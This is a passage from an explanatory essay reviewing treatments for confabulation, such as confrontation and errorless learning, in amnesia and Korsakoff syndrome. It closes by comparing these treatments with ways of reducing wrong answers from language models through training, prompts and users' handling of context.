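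Long and careful confrontation sometimes works only partly. Mattioli and colleagues (1999) held weekly sessions for two years with a 51-year-old man who had a head injury. They reviewed events in his life using photographs and letters, recorded the conversation, and played it back so he could find his errors. He confabulated less about general facts of his life, but no less about particular events.

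General rehabilitation may also leave confabulation largely intact. Mills and colleagues (2006) studied patients with ruptured aneurysms. Therapists helped the patients practise everyday tasks, such as cooking, and taught them to use planners. The patients became more independent, but eight of 13 continued to confabulate.

*Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) reviewed 11 studies and found that most of the treatments reduced or eliminated confabulations, but judged most of the studies to be of poor quality. Ten of the 13 studies in Brooks's review were case studies, and clinicians are more likely to publish a case that went well, so the published success rate probably exaggerates how often treatment works.

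### Errorless learning

Errorless learning prevents mistakes, whereas the treatments described so far let patients make them and then correct them. In its best-known experiment, Baddeley and Wilson (1994) compared people who had severe memory loss to healthy young and older adults. *Memory rehabilitation*, a 2022 review, describes the two conditions. In one, participants saw the first letters of a word, such as "BR", and guessed the word. In the other, the researcher immediately supplied the whole word, "BREAD". Each of the 16 people with amnesia learned better without guessing.

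Suppose someone sees "BR", guesses "BRUSH", hears that the answer is "BREAD" and later sees "BR" again. A healthy person can remember that they said "BRUSH" and were wrong. A person with amnesia may consciously remember neither the guess nor the correction, but "BRUSH" still comes to mind more easily because they have said it once. Baddeley and Wilson attributed this to implicit memory, which influences what people do without their remembering why.

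*Designing Serious Computer Games for People With Moderate and Advanced Dementia*, a pilot study, applies the same reasoning to dementia and notes that researchers still disagree about whether errors help or hinder learning. Amnesia probably doesn't fully explain why avoiding errors helps. One of the studies summarised in *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* found that young and older adults both learned better without errors and benefited equally.

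People with Korsakoff syndrome seem good candidates for errorless learning because they can often still learn skills through practice. A 2023 review, *Neuropsychiatric and Neuropsychological Aspects of Alcohol-Related Cognitive Disorders*, describes the method as theoretically ideal for them. But *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, a 2015 review, found only four studies, of mixed quality. In one, a patient learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid more successfully with errorless learning than by trial and error.

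A larger study by Rensen and colleagues (2019) measured confabulation directly. Fifty-one people with Korsakoff syndrome in Dutch care homes learned everyday tasks by the errorless method, while 31 others received their usual care. Provoked confabulations decreased significantly only in the trained group, and spontaneous confabulations did not change in either group.

The training covered practical tasks rather than false memories, so it is unclear why confabulation decreased. According to Brooks, the method also involved avoiding questions and confrontation, and giving patients the correct information. Patients may have produced fewer provoked confabulations only because people asked them fewer questions. That would still make daily life easier, but it would not mean the patients had become better at rejecting false memories. The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random,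 and their measure relied on reports from people who knew the patients.

### Preventing errors or confronting them

Triviño's patients improved, even though they should have learned their own errors during the sessions if people with amnesia keep their wrong guesses. Several differences may explain the improvement.

Triviño's treatment aimed to teach patients a way of answering, and the final test used different items from the nine sessions, so a patient could forget every practiced item and still improve on the test. Errorless learning aims to teach a particular fact or routine, such as the way to the dining room, and a wrong guess competes directly with what the patient is supposed to learn.

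The two methods also overlap. Triviño's therapist discouraged guessing, which Baddeley and Wilson required only in their errorful condition. *The Use of an Errorless Learning Application to Support Re-Learning*, a 2022 study, cites reviews suggesting that people with Korsakoff syndrome learn skills best when a task gives feedback and allows only a few possible responses.

The patients may also differ. Triviño's patients had severe memory problems, but their abstract reasoning was normal on average, which may have helped them compare an answer with the evidence. None of the 13 studies in Brooks's review compared the two approaches in similar patients, so the choice between them depends mostly on clinical judgement.

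Brooks surveyed 44 psychologists and interviewed eight of them about how they balance challenging false memories with going along with them. They avoided challenging patients who were acutely disoriented or had little insight, because it could cause distress and strengthen the false memory. They preferred to build trust first and confront patients later in rehabilitation. One suggested starting with the beliefs a patient holds least firmly.

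Fish and Forrester (2018) combined the approaches in treating a 24-year-old man who had had a head injury three and a half years earlier. In weekly psychology sessions, he learned to investigate doubtful memories like a detective, using a checklist. If he raised a doubtful memory between sessions, staff asked him to leave it until the next one. This kept corrections systematic and avoided arguments. He became less confused and distressed, and he and his family reported fewer confabulations.

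Confrontation therefore seems most promising when someone can show the evidence immediately and the patient can compare it with their answer. Prevention makes more sense when a patient has to learn one specific thing, or when nobody can prove what happened.

### What a model could practise and what a user could do

Triviño's patients confabulated less after three weeks of practice. Nine rounds of feedback in a chat would not change a model's weights, so the closest counterpart to this practice is further training. TruthRL, for example, trains a model by giving it a higher reward for abstaining than for answering wrongly.

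That training is likely to make a model give fewer right answers, whereas the patients gave many more. This may be because the patients were recalling things they had seen minutes earlier. Closer attention could help them do that, but it cannot give a model a fact it lacks. A fairer equivalent would be to train a model on questions about documents in its context and check each answer against the text.

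Developers could also train models to answer the question about sources, because software can record which words a user supplied and which the model produced. When Ranjan and colleagues gave models feedback on such answers within a conversation, overall accuracy barely changed. The patients' source errors fell by half over three weeks, but nobody knows whether further training would do the same for models.

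Other parts of the treatments can be adapted to models without training. Showing a patient the original item again resembles giving a model a sentence that contains the answer, as Tran did. The advice not to guess can go into a model's instructions.

To prevent errors, a user can supply all the relevant information before asking for an answer. If the model has already guessed wrong, deleting its earlier replies removes the guess from its context completely, which no therapist can do with a patient's memory.
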